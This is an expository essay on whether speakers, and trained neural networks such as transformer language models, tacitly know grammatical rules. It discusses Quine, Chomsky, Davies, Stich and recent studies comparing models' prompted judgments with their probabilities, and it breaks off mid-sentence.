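# Tacit Knowledge of Grammar: The Criteria and Whether Trained Neural Networks Meet Them

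## Fitting a rule, being guided by it, and how a network computes

Tacit knowledge of grammar is the knowledge speakers seem to have of their language's rules although they cannot state them. A grammar here is a finite set of rules or principles that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and how those sentences are structured. Since the 1960s, linguists and philosophers have disputed whether speakers really know such rules or only behave as if they did. The dispute now extends to large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, because they produce grammatical English although nobody programmed a grammar into them.

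When an English speaker says "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. If asked for the rule, the speaker may say that verbs match their subjects, but few people could explain the harder part, how to find the subject of an arbitrary sentence. The linguist's rule, that a verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject, correctly describes what the speaker does. That description leaves open what it would take for the rule to guide the speaker.

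Perhaps nothing would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* offers the comparison of a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations describes the cyclist's movements, and the cyclist needs no knowledge of them to stay upright. If speakers stand to grammar as cyclists stand to mechanics, then talk of knowing the rules is idle, and the burden of argument falls on anyone who thinks otherwise. (Noam Chomsky, the linguist whose work began the debate, also held that people are born knowing principles common to all languages. One can reject that claim and still hold that adult speakers know the rules of English.)

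### Quine's challenge

*Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, by the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), gave the doubt its best-known form. Quine imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that draws on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one due to the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that exactly the same infinite set of word strings is well formed under each. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

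For Quine, behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause the behaviour, which Quine thinks requires the person to know the rule and be able to state it. By this standard, both grammars fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them, except when they occasionally apply rules they learned at school.

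Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between, a rule that speakers heed without being able to put it into words. Chomsky later called this relation "cognizing". Quine granted that because speakers can produce endlessly many sentences, they cannot have learned each one separately and must have acquired some habit of building sentences as trees of phrases within phrases. But he thought the further claim that speakers unconsciously favour one grammar over an extensionally equivalent one was obscure.

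A toy case shows how two grammars can agree on every string and still differ. English allows "very cold", "very very cold" and so on without limit. Here are two rules for the run of "very"s, where V stands for any such run and the bar means "or":

- V → very V | very
- V → V very | very

Each rule generates every run of one or more "very"s and nothing else, so asking speakers which runs are good English will never provide evidence for one rule over the other. The rules do, however, group the words differently. For a run of three, the first yields (very (very very)) and the second yields ((very very) very).

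Quine argued that the claim about what speakers unconsciously prefer has content only if there are rival grammars that differ appreciably and are about equally manageable. If real languages are so complicated that any rival to the simplest grammar of English would be hopelessly contrived, the grammarian can go on choosing the simplest rules that mark off the right sentences, and the claim about speakers adds nothing. Quine thought workable rivals likely, since mathematicians often find different sets of axioms for the same theorems. The same difficulty arises for theories of meaning, because their axioms about words yield theorems about whole sentences, and more than one set of axioms will yield the same theorems.

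Quine then asked what evidence could settle the matter. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real does not help, because the investigator has no test for "real" parts and so does not yet know what the question means. Grammarians can state rules for building new sentences more easily in terms of phrases than in terms of bare strings, but that would be a good reason to draw trees even if speakers had no preference among them. Quine allowed that speakers might be disposed to make or accept only certain transformations of a sentence, or only certain inferences from it, and that such dispositions could in principle favour one grammar. He did not rule out that an inquiry of this kind would succeed, but first wanted to know what would count as success.

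Quine's argument is hard to resist as an argument about verdicts on sentences, but its restriction on evidence is a weakness. He required any difference between two kinds of implicit guidance to be connected to a speaker's dispositions to observable behaviour. Yet he had defined guiding in terms of cause and effect, and many of the causes of speech lie inside the speaker. Two schoolboys who speak alike may differ in what goes on between hearing a question and answering it. Nobody could examine those internal processes in 1970, but people can examine the ones in an artificial network.

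Better test cases can settle some doubts about what a system has learned, but not Quine's, which concerns extensionally equivalent rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test did not reveal this. "Horse" and "watermark" are not extensionally equivalent, and one picture of a horse without the watermark is enough to distinguish them. Similarly, "agree with the subject" and "agree with the first noun" both give "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", but after "the cabinet's keys" the first rule gives "are" and the second gives "is".

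### Three grades of possessing a rule

In a 1990 discussion of whether networks can know rules, the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three ways in which a system may possess a rule. The weakest is conformity, in which the system's outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it may equally conform to a rule about slitted and round pupils, and conformity alone does not single out either rule.

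Explicit representation is at the strong end. The system stores the rule and retrieves it when needed, as the expert system Cyc does with the statements its programmers entered in its knowledge base. A question-answering program of this sort returns "Paris" because it looked up a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The statement helps cause the answer, and citing it explains the answer.

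Tacit knowledge is the intermediate grade. The system stores no statement of the rule, but the rule describes a structure inside the system that helps to cause its behaviour. A machine with a long table pairing each subject phrase with the right verb form conforms to the agreement rule. A program with a line of code that selects a plural verb whenever the subject is plural represents the rule explicitly. A third machine has neither, but every plural subject puts it into the same internal state, and that state makes whatever verb comes next plural. This machine is a candidate for tacit knowledge. Davies, building on work by Gareth Evans, made this kind of shared internal cause central to his account of tacit knowledge.

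In *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, the psychologist Sally Andrews applies Davies's distinctions to real models of reading aloud. Any model that gives a plausible pronunciation to an invented word shows knowledge of spelling rules in the weakest sense. "Dual-route" models contain the rules explicitly, along with a procedure that divides up the letters and finds the rule for each part. "Multiple-level" models contain no explicit rules, only layers of units that stand for words and parts of words. But every word with a given part activates the same unit, so the part has a causal role in the pronunciation. Andrews reports that experimenters had found it impossible to tell the two kinds of model apart by their empirical predictions, a problem close to Quine's.

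Davies's top grade does not quite match Quine's notion of guidance, because Quine's schoolboy must be able to state the rule, and a system can represent a rule explicitly without being able to report it. Some philosophers have thought that people are like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Matthews's description of a "Received View" on which speakers have an explicit internal representation of their grammar and use it in talking and understanding. The border between tacit and explicit can also shift with the definition. Budding considers a network that has learned subject–verb agreement and in which researchers can find the rule only with special tools. The network's knowledge is tacit if "tacit" means hard to read off, but if it means impossible to describe as a rule even in principle, then finding the rule shows that the knowledge was explicit all along. Quine's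 challenge concerns the lower border, between a rule that merely fits what a system does and a rule that matches something at work inside it.

### How a network computes

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, for example one that turns negative totals into zero:

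a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training fixes a network's weights, which then stay the same for every sentence, while its activations change with each input. So any lasting grasp of English the network has is in its weights, and anything it registers about a particular sentence, such as that the subject is plural, is in its activations.

Large language models acquire their weights by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The weights start out as random numbers. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes an error, normally −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually follows. If that word is "are" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at a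 probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. No one tells the network what a subject is or labels a sentence as ungrammatical at any stage.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that works well for words that depend on other words much earlier in the text. A transformer first turns each word into a long list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Each position in the text keeps a vector through every layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it.

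Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the larger the share the head gives that position. It then mixes a third set of vectors, the "values", in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. Each layer has many heads with different weights, so they can carry different information. The MLP ("multilayer perceptron") blocks work on one position at a time. They pass its vector through a layer of ordinary units, of the kind described above, and add the result to the stream.

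After the last layer the network computes a score z for each word in the vocabulary from the vector at the final position. It converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one by the formula

p(word) = e^z(word) / (sum of e^z over all words)

The relative probability of two words depends only on the difference between their scores. If "are" scores 2 points higher than "is", it is about 7.4 times as probable. The network never labels a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical, so an investigator has to infer its grammatical preferences from comparisons like this one.

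Suppose a transformer has read "the keys to the cabinet" and must predict the next word. It predicts from the vector at the last position, "cabinet", which starts out with information about a singular noun. The plural noun "keys" is three positions back, and only attention can bring that information forward. A few attention heads might pick out the subject of any sentence and copy its number to the position before the verb, where later components raise the scores of all plural verbs together. Alternatively, the network might use separate routes for different words, so that "keys" raises the score of "are" by one route, "boxes" raises it by another, and "have" depends on other routes. Both arrangements could give the same probabilities for every sentence, just as the Danish schoolboys all sound alike.

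Neither arrangement involves a stored statement of the rule, since a network processes an input through its weights without using a list of rules. Individual weights do not usually correspond to individual rules either, because networks tend to code each item as a pattern across many units, which also help code other items. For this reason Budding, following Davies, denies that neural networks have explicit knowledge of rules. That leaves conformity and tacit knowledge, which outputs alone cannot distinguish when two systems agree on every sentence. But an experimenter can record every activation in a network, change one mid-computation and see which predictions change. If the network uses a single state to predict many plural verbs, changing that state should affect all of them, whereas changing one route in the patchwork should affect only the cases that use it.

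Experiments of this kind look for a shared cause, but philosophers disagree about whether finding one shows that a rule is tacitly known. Some require more than a shared cause, and others require something different, such as a match between the steps of a grammatical derivation and the steps of processing in time. The questions about trained networks are therefore which criterion separates a rule that a system tacitly knows from one that its behaviour merely fits, and whether the networks' weights meet that criterion.

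## Chomsky: speakers cognize a grammar

Chomsky answered that a known rule, unlike one that merely fits what speakers say, belongs to a system in the speaker's mind. He wrote in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized a generative grammar", meaning a grammar explicit enough to give the structure of every sentence without relying on an intelligent reader to fill the gaps. He called this knowledge "competence" and contrasted it with "performance", the actual use of language, with its false starts and changes of plan. Higginbotham (1982) observed in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory* that "competence" was an unfortunate term because it suggests a skill, which is not what Chomsky meant.

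An example from *Aspects* shows what Chomsky meant. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" look alike, but the two verbs behave differently when the clause after them is made passive. "I expected a specialist to examine John" is true in the same circumstances as "I expected John to be examined by a specialist". But "I persuaded a specialist to examine John" and "I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist" report different events, because a different person is persuaded. Chomsky's explanation is that "persuade" takes both an object and a clause, while "expect" takes only a clause. English speakers respect this difference without noticing it. As far as Chomsky could discover, no grammar of English had pointed it out, and his own earlier sketches had missed it.

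In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky defended the claim against Quine, whom he took to hold that truth in the study of language differs from truth in physics. According to Hornstein's *Noam Chomsky* (1998), Chomsky replied that the evidence fits more than one theory in every science, and that linguistics is no worse off than the others.

Many philosophers also objected to the word "knowledge", since speakers cannot state the rules they supposedly know. Higginbotham reports that Chomsky, in several places, offered these critics a technical substitute, "cognizing", which is now associated with *Rules and Representations* (1980). To cognize a grammar is to be in a mental state with the structure of knowledge, whether or not one is conscious of its content or has any justification for it. A speaker cognizes particular facts, such as that "I had a book stolen" has at least three meanings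 (a thief took my book, I got someone to steal a book, I almost managed to steal one). A speaker also cognizes the rules from which such facts follow and the innate principles that limit what a human grammar can be. Chomsky's summary of the 1980 book treats "knowing a grammar" as the basic relation and knowing a language as derived from it.

### Whether knowing a language is an ability

Some philosophers think that a speaker's knowledge of a language is a skill. For Anthony Kenny, knowing a language is being able to speak it, understand it and perhaps read it. Michael Devitt counts linguistic competence as knowing how, like knowing how to swim, rather than knowing that something is so. On this view, a grammar may describe what speakers do without being in their minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a popular argument for this view. If knowing a proposition requires understanding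 a language in which to frame it, then understanding a language cannot consist in knowing propositions, or nobody could ever learn a first language. A defender of tacit knowledge can reply that the mind does not frame the rules in English or any other spoken language.

Chomsky objects that ability can change while knowledge stays the same. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in 1986, he imagines that Jones takes a course in public speaking and comes to speak and understand better without learning anything new about English. Smith, who has Parkinson's disease, loses all ability to speak and understand until the drug L-Dopa restores it. (Chomsky adds that the case need only be possible, whatever the medical facts.) If knowing English were the ability to use it, Smith would have lost English completely and then regained it from a drug. But the same drug would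 restore Japanese to a Japanese speaker, so it cannot have supplied the language. Smith kept something particular to English while the ability was gone, and Chomsky calls this knowledge of English.

Quine described a language as a set of dispositions to verbal behaviour. Chomsky objects that identical twins with the same history may be disposed to say different things in the same circumstances, yet still speak the same language by any sensible standard.

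Kenny had already answered an earlier version of the Smith case, in which a brain injury prevents a person from using English, even in thought, until it heals. He suggested that the patient keeps the ability to speak English and loses only the ability to exercise it. Chomsky replied that Kenny had invented this retained "ability", which Chomsky called "K-ability". He said it had all the properties of knowledge but lacked the usual connection to what a person can do. He granted that a swimmer whose arms and legs are tied can still be said to have the ability to swim, but thought that case was entirely different.

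Ordinary usage supports Chomsky less than he supposed. In *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, Tsohatzidis (2020) gives the example of a sleeping footballer, who cannot play at that moment, though nobody would say that the skill disappears every night and returns every morning without practice. The obstacle is in the player's own brain, as it was in Smith's, so Chomsky cannot set this case aside as he did the case of the swimmer tied up with ropes. Kenny could also answer the Jones example fairly easily, by saying that the course improved Jones's delivery but did not change the ability to speak English.

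Kenny's defence succeeds, but in making it he concedes what Chomsky most needs, that speakers have a lasting internal state. If Smith can still speak English in Kenny's sense while unable to understand a word, something about Smith's present condition must make that true of English and not of Japanese. Both sides therefore accept such a state, though they disagree about what to call it. Neither has shown that it contains rules. A long memorised table that paired subjects with verb forms could survive Parkinson's disease just as well as a grammar could.

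Tsohatzidis also offers a counterexample to Chomsky's view. Suppose a child of English-speaking parents suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth that prevents all use of language, even in thought, and dies at ten. A post-mortem finds that the language centres of its brain are as well developed as anyone's. Tsohatzidis thinks the child obviously never knew English and that Chomsky would have to say it did. But Chomsky holds that a child acquires English only through exposure to it, so if the damage kept speech from reaching the language centres, he can agree that the child knew no English. If speech did reach them and they developed as any English speaker's do, it is not obvious that the child knew no English. If the child had recovered at ten and immediately begun to speak fluently, most people would conclude that it had been learning English all along.

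Chomsky also complains that the ability view discourages inquiry. Saying that writing a brilliant quartet is "just like" riding a bicycle, a matter of knowing how, explains nothing about either. The interesting question in each case is what internal structure makes the performance possible. The complaint is fair, though a philosopher who thinks of knowledge as ability can ask the same question.

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Devitt argued that linguistics is not part of psychology, that the idea of rules represented in the mind is implausible and unsupported, and that grammars describe the spoken and written symbols people produce. According to Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, Devitt is attacking a view that Chomsky rejects, that speakers are related to grammatical rules as believers are to propositions. Slezak prefers a comparison with Descartes's theory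 of vision. Descartes proposed that the mind judges distance by a calculation like a surveyor's triangulation, using the separation and direction of the two eyes. A person who sees that a tree is far away cannot report this calculation, but it may still explain what the person sees. This reply answers Devitt's charge, but if speakers neither state the rules nor consult them as propositions, it is harder to say how having the rules differs from behaving as they require.

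### Whether it is knowledge that something is so

Cognizing also differs from the usual account of knowing facts. Philosophers ordinarily expect a person who knows something to have some justification for believing it. On Chomsky's account, as Hornstein explains, a speaker knows English because he was born with a human language faculty and grew up normally among English speakers, and no further question of justification arises. The speaker also doesn't need to be aware of the rules, most of which Chomsky thought could not become conscious. The rules involve concepts such as "noun phrase" that many fluent speakers have never acquired.

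Chomsky does not consider speakers' lack of awareness of their grammar a problem. Suppose a theory perfectly described everything that happens between sound waves reaching the ear and the listener understanding a sentence. He argues that nobody in other sciences would also require the listener to be conscious of the process.

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1971) argued in *What Every Speaker Knows* that, beyond how to speak, there is nothing, or nothing interesting, that all speakers must know simply as speakers. He reasoned that when a supposed case of knowledge is very unlike the clear cases, we should call it knowledge only if doing so explains something that would otherwise go unexplained. People who know a fact can usually assert it, and can at least understand a sentence that states it, but many competent speakers could never understand the principles of universal grammar. For Stich,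 even if a theory of those principles correctly describes how children are predisposed to learn, it doesn't follow that children know the theory, just as a cannonball doesn't know the theory of projectiles that correctly describes its path.

The comparison with projectiles is weaker than it looks when applied to the rules of a particular language. All projectiles obey the same laws and have nothing to learn. English and Japanese speakers respond differently to the same sounds because of what they acquired in childhood, so they must differ internally. This is a good reason to posit an acquired internal state, but not yet a reason to call that state knowledge.

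Stich applied the same reasoning to particular facts, where the case for knowledge looks strongest. He imagined a Bedouin who always turns the right way at a dry riverbed on the way from the oasis to the village. The correct bearing is 30 degrees north by northwest, but the Bedouin has no concept of compass points or degrees. It seems wrong to say he knows that one must turn 30 degrees north by northwest, and equally wrong to say that a speaker with no concept of grammaticality knows that a string is grammatical. An opponent can reply that the Bedouin knows one must turn *this* way, and that the speaker knows *this* string belongs with those others.

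Stich accepted the reply but denied that the speaker had known it since childhood. He argued that speakers learn that a sentence sounds right when they hear it, as people learn how a wine tastes by tasting it, and that in childhood they acquired the capacity to make such discoveries. His evidence was that speakers can give no grounds for judging that two sentences sound alike, which is typical of reports about present experience and, he thought, never true of long-standing beliefs. The contrast is doubtful, since people often keep a belief long after forgetting the evidence for it, and Stich admitted that he was more convinced than his arguments warranted. The perceptual model may still be right, but it is compatible with an internalised grammar, because the capacity to judge new sentences needs a mechanism. In *Aspects*, Chomsky had already compared a grammar to a theory of vision, which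 must describe the mechanisms that determine what people see.

In 1969 Thomas Nagel proposed a way to keep saying that speakers know the rules of their grammar. Before crediting a patient with an unconscious belief, psychoanalysts look for the patient to recognise it "from the inside" when it is presented clearly and in the right circumstances. It is not enough that the belief would fit the patient's behaviour, or that the patient could infer it by observing his or her own conduct. Nagel thought that speakers often recognise accurate statements of grammatical rules in the same way, and that where such recognition is possible in principle, there is good reason to speak of knowledge.

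Stich agreed that an attribution of unconscious knowledge must have something extra to explain, but denied that real grammatical rules supply it. One rule then current for forming the passive was:

NP₁ – Aux – V – NP₂ ⇒ NP₂ – Aux + be + en – V – by + NP₁

Here NP stands for a noun phrase, Aux for an auxiliary, V for a verb and "en" for the participle ending. The rule turns "John will kick the ball" into "the ball will be kicked by John". Nobody who reads the rule feels that they knew it all along. Even a linguist has to work out its consequences and compare them with judgments about sentences. Nagel could answer that he required recognition only in principle, and simple rules such as subject–verb agreement do seem familiar once stated. But when Chomsky's examples show a speaker the difference between "persuade" and "expect", the speaker recognises a fact about those sentences, while the rule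 that explains the fact remains a hypothesis.

In 1968, Jerry Fodor gave an argument for tacit knowledge that did not depend on recognition. He considered a person who can do something, such as snap their fingers, but cannot explain how. He concluded that the person tacitly knows a certain sequence of operations if the best possible simulation of the behaviour works by running through that sequence, and if the sequence correctly answers the question of how to do it. He relied on the principle that like effects have like causes. If the machine's output comes from its program, and a person's behaviour is of the same type, one may infer that the person is running something like that program.

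Fodor's inference depends on one simulation being better than all the others. Where two programs simulate the behaviour equally well, as happened with the models of reading aloud that Andrews discussed, like effects have come from unlike causes, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. Stich objected that a grammar specifies which strings are sentences but not how to recognise one. Indefinitely many procedures would recognise the sentences of a given grammar. Some build candidate sentences from its rules and look for a match, while others make no use of the rules. Fodor's argument would therefore show that speakers know their procedure, which need not include the grammar. Fodor's best answer is Chomsky's prediction in *Aspects* that any reasonable model of language use would contain the grammar as a basic component. If that is true of the optimal simulation, the argument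 does show that speakers know the grammar, but someone would first have to establish that it is true.

Higginbotham instead took these disputes to show that analytic philosophers have worked with too narrow a concept of knowledge. He thought the more pressing question for linguists is whether attributing a grammar to a speaker correctly describes the speaker's mental state at all. Chomsky's programme requires that it be true or false that a person has grammar G, but whether having G counts as knowing G can be settled later.

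### Equivalent grammars and non-human speakers

Chomsky thought there was plainly a fact about which of several extensionally equivalent grammars a speaker has. In his Madrid lecture he argued that Quine doubted this because he mistakenly took the infinite set of sentences as given and the grammar as a convenient way of listing it. A child hears only a finite sample of speech and develops some internal system in response, and the nature of that system is an ordinary scientific question. Nineteenth-century chemists were in a similar position when they described elements by their valence without knowing the physical facts behind it.

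This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that there is a fact to discover, but it gives no test for discovering it. A speaker cognizes whichever of the two rules for strings of "very" belongs to his or her mental structure, but the notion of cognizing doesn't specify what would have to happen in the brain for it to be one rule and not the other. Chomsky also rules out an easy appeal to the order in which people process words, because he insists that a grammatical derivation implies nothing about how a speaker or hearer constructs a sentence.

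Chomsky did have one way of choosing between grammars that fit the same data, which he called explanatory adequacy. The right grammar is the one that a child's innate principles would select from the limited speech the child hears. Such considerations led him to replace the passive rule above with a very general rule that moves noun phrases, together with general conditions that block unwanted results such as "was jumped by John". The general rule is easier to acquire because the conditions are innate, so the child does not have to learn them. But this method requires knowing what the innate principles are, and in 1965 Chomsky conceded that linguists could not come close to a hypothesis detailed enough to explain how children learn language. The method also might not decide between two equivalent grammars, because a child might learn both equally easily.

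Nothing so far restricts cognizing to human beings. Chomsky uses "mind" to mean the brain described at a suitable level of abstraction, and an artificial network's internal organisation can also be described abstractly. To cognize a grammar, the network would not need to be conscious of its rules or justified in holding them. It could make occasional errors, since people who know a rule also break it by accident, but fluent English alone would not be enough.

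Chomsky believes that the innate principles are unique to humans. In his contribution to the *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, he contrasts his granddaughter, who picked out the speech in her surroundings and went on to acquire a language, with her kitten, which could have the same experience without even picking out the speech. Unlike the kitten, a language model learns to produce grammatical English, but it does not start from principles specific to grammar, as Chomsky believes the child does. Its design and training still make some solutions easier to reach than others.

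If cognizing a grammar requires the human endowment, then by definition no such network cognizes one, whatever is going on inside it. One can instead set the innate principles aside and ask only whether the network has the rules of English, as one can for an adult speaker without taking a view on how the speaker acquired them. But explanatory adequacy then cannot help choose between equivalent grammars, because it relied on what a human child brings to learning. To say that a network cognizes one of those grammars is to say that its weights contain that grammar's rules and not the others', and Chomsky does not explain what it would mean for weights to contain rules.

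## Stich: the states that store grammar are not beliefs

Stich denied in 1971 that speakers know the rules of their grammar, but he left open whether something in them stores those rules. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called the states that would store them "subdoxastic", meaning that they carry information and help cause beliefs without being beliefs. The term applies to the stored rules but, unlike Chomsky's "cognizing", not to a speaker's verdicts on particular sentences.

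### Three examples and two marks of belief

Suppose a woman with no training in grammar learns from a few examples to sort sentences into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". She hears a new sentence and says, and presumably believes, that it is grammatical, but she cannot say how she reached this belief. Some mechanism must lead from hearing the sentence to forming the belief, and Stich thought it plausible that this mechanism uses stored information about the grammar of her language. The states that store this information help to cause her belief, but he found it intuitively obvious that they are not beliefs themselves.

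His second example comes from vision. In an experiment by Julesz, each eye saw a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The only clue to depth was the disparity between the two images. Viewers believe that some dots look nearer but cannot say why. Their visual systems must register the disparity, and the states that register it are subdoxastic.

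In the third example, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but most could not identify any difference. Something in them had detected the larger pupils and influenced what they believed.

Stich thought that two features of belief explain these intuitions. One is that beliefs are accessible to consciousness. Adults who believe something will normally say so when asked, if they are paying attention and want to be truthful. Nobody assents to the rules of their grammar in this way, and if people could, writing a grammar would be far less work. Stich explained the apparent exceptions, the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, as cases where some mechanism blocks access that the person would otherwise have. He admitted that a similar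 block might conceivably explain our ignorance of grammar, and that we might then be willing to call the stored rules beliefs.

Inferential integration, Stich's other mark of belief, is a better test than access in the case of the photographs, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. Someone who believes that the pupils are larger in one photograph, and then learns that the earlobes are larger too, can conclude that several features are larger. Hess's subjects would be unlikely to draw that conclusion if they learned about the earlobes.

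The same holds for grammar. Let r be a rule that your language-processing mechanism stores, and suppose you come to believe that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that he is, because the stored rule does not combine with your new belief. If you also *believed* r, perhaps because you had read it in a textbook, you probably would draw the conclusion, even if the textbook were wrong. A linguist may both store the rule and believe it, but only the belief can serve as a premise.

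The isolation also holds in the other direction, from beliefs to these states. You could come to believe that a dot is displaced by a certain amount on your left retina by reading an instrument or trusting an expert, but neither would produce the state your visual system uses to judge depth. Stich did not claim that the isolation is complete. Stored grammatical information leads to beliefs about what somebody has just said and which sentences are grammatical, but to little else.

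In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The encyclopedia's example is Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse the soup, keep her friends away from it, serve it to her enemies, or take a spoonful a day to build up immunity. A laboratory rat that has learned to avoid the soup does nothing else with what it has learned, so it has no such belief. Evans was writing about theories of meaning, but his condition applies to beliefs on any subject, so it covers syntax too. A stored rule of agreement helps a speaker to talk, understand and judge sentences. But a speaker who wanted to win a bet about how English grammar works could not use the stored rule directly, and would have to work it out from examples as a linguist does.

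### Whether the difference is one of principle

Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) did not allow for this distinction. Harman held that perceivers infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that these inferences begin with the stimulation of the retina. He also held that any premise in an inference is a belief, so he counted retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich was willing to accept that inference begins at the retina if research shows that perceptual processes are enough like ordinary reasoning, but he rejected the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference.

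The disagreement is about more than the word "belief". If accessible, well-connected states differ from isolated ones, anyone who calls them all beliefs will need a new name for the first kind. Harman also had trouble saying what a person with a stimulated retina believes. The belief cannot be that the retina is being stimulated, since most people know nothing about their retinas. He suggested that its content might be impossible to put into words, which Stich reasonably took as a concession that such states are unlike ordinary beliefs.

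Martin Davies accepted the distinction in 1989 but thought that Stich's two marks depended on a third. *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky 2007) sets out Davies's reasons for thinking that access to consciousness cannot by itself separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. Some beliefs are unconscious. People also reason by rules that belong to ordinary thought but that they cannot state, as when they infer "the shop is shut" from "if it's Sunday, the shop is shut" and "it's Sunday". And a subdoxastic state might regularly cause a conscious twinge, which would not make the twinge a belief.

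Davies proposed that the difference lies in whether a person must have the relevant concepts. Nobody can believe that water is odourless without the concepts of water and of being odourless. He explained what having concepts involves using Evans's generality constraint, which implies that anyone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is tired can also think that Anna is tired. Subdoxastic states need not meet this constraint, because a system that carries the information that Ben is tired may be unable to carry any information about Anna. Davies was chiefly interested in tacit knowledge of meaning, but his proposal applies readily to syntax. A speaker may store the rule that a verb agrees with the head noun of its subject without having the concept of a head noun. Such a speaker can neither call the rule to mind nor reason from it, which would explain both of Stich's marks.

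Linguists are a problem for this explanation because they have the concept of a head noun, yet the rule stored in their language-processing mechanism is as isolated as anyone else's. Davies can reply that believing the rule requires the concept, whereas storing it does not. That preserves the distinction, but a lack of concepts can no longer explain why the linguist's stored rule is isolated.

Skidelsky argues that none of the three marks establishes a difference in principle, and that concept possession fails by Davies's own standard. She cites Mark Richard's (1994) counterexamples to inferential integration. In one, a man believes that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and he believes that Clemens is asleep. If he doesn't know that Twain is Clemens, he won't expect trouble, though both states are plainly beliefs. So a stored rule might fail to combine with a belief only because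 the two represent the same thing in different forms. Richard also points out that if every regular causal route counts as an inference, a stored rule that leads to one belief also leads to everything that follows from that belief.

The first counterexample is weaker than it looks. Telling the man that Twain is Clemens removes the obstacle, and he can then reason from his old belief about Clemens. Telling a speaker that her grammar contains r gives her a new belief in r, and she reasons from that new belief. The second counterexample is stronger, because it shows that how isolated a state is depends on which routes one counts. Stich described stored rules as "largely" isolated and admitted that intuition is less firm about the photographs. His marks are best understood as describing a difference of degree, which may be important to psychologists even if it doesn't define belief exactly.

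All of these criteria concern whether a state counts as a belief, or as knowledge if knowledge requires belief. They do not determine whether a rule plays a causal role. Stich made a causal role part of his definition of subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs. A speaker who stores one of the two equivalent rules for strings of "very" is exactly as unable to report it or reason from it as a speaker who stores the other, so neither access nor integration shows which rule a speaker has, or whether the speaker stores any rule at all. Stich assumed for the sake of argument that speakers store rules, but suspected that they do not. A neural network could therefore fail every test of belief and still have a rule guiding its output. Showing that a rule guides the output requires a criterion about causes, such as Evans and Davies's demand for a single cause behind all the cases that fall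 under the rule.

### What models say about sentences and what they predict

The distinction still raises the question of whether the same states produce a language model's verdicts on sentences and the probabilities it assigns to them. In Stich's account, stored grammatical information helps to cause human speakers' verdicts. An investigator can ask a model for its verdicts and also read off its probabilities. If the same states produce both, the two should largely agree.

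Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made an early systematic comparison of two ways to measure a model's predictions. For example, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet". One can also quote that phrase in a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. If a model's answers matched its predictions perfectly, both methods would give identical results. Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For grammar they used 735 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

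Comparing probabilities almost always gave results at least as accurate as asking questions. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from simple next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers are not conclusive evidence that it lacks a rule, because its probabilities may reflect a rule that its answers don't. They suggested that if Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, the probabilities correspond to competence and the answers to performance.

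Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the comparison to 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training sets). They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight wordings of the question. For sentences S₁ and S₂, they measured a model's direct preference as

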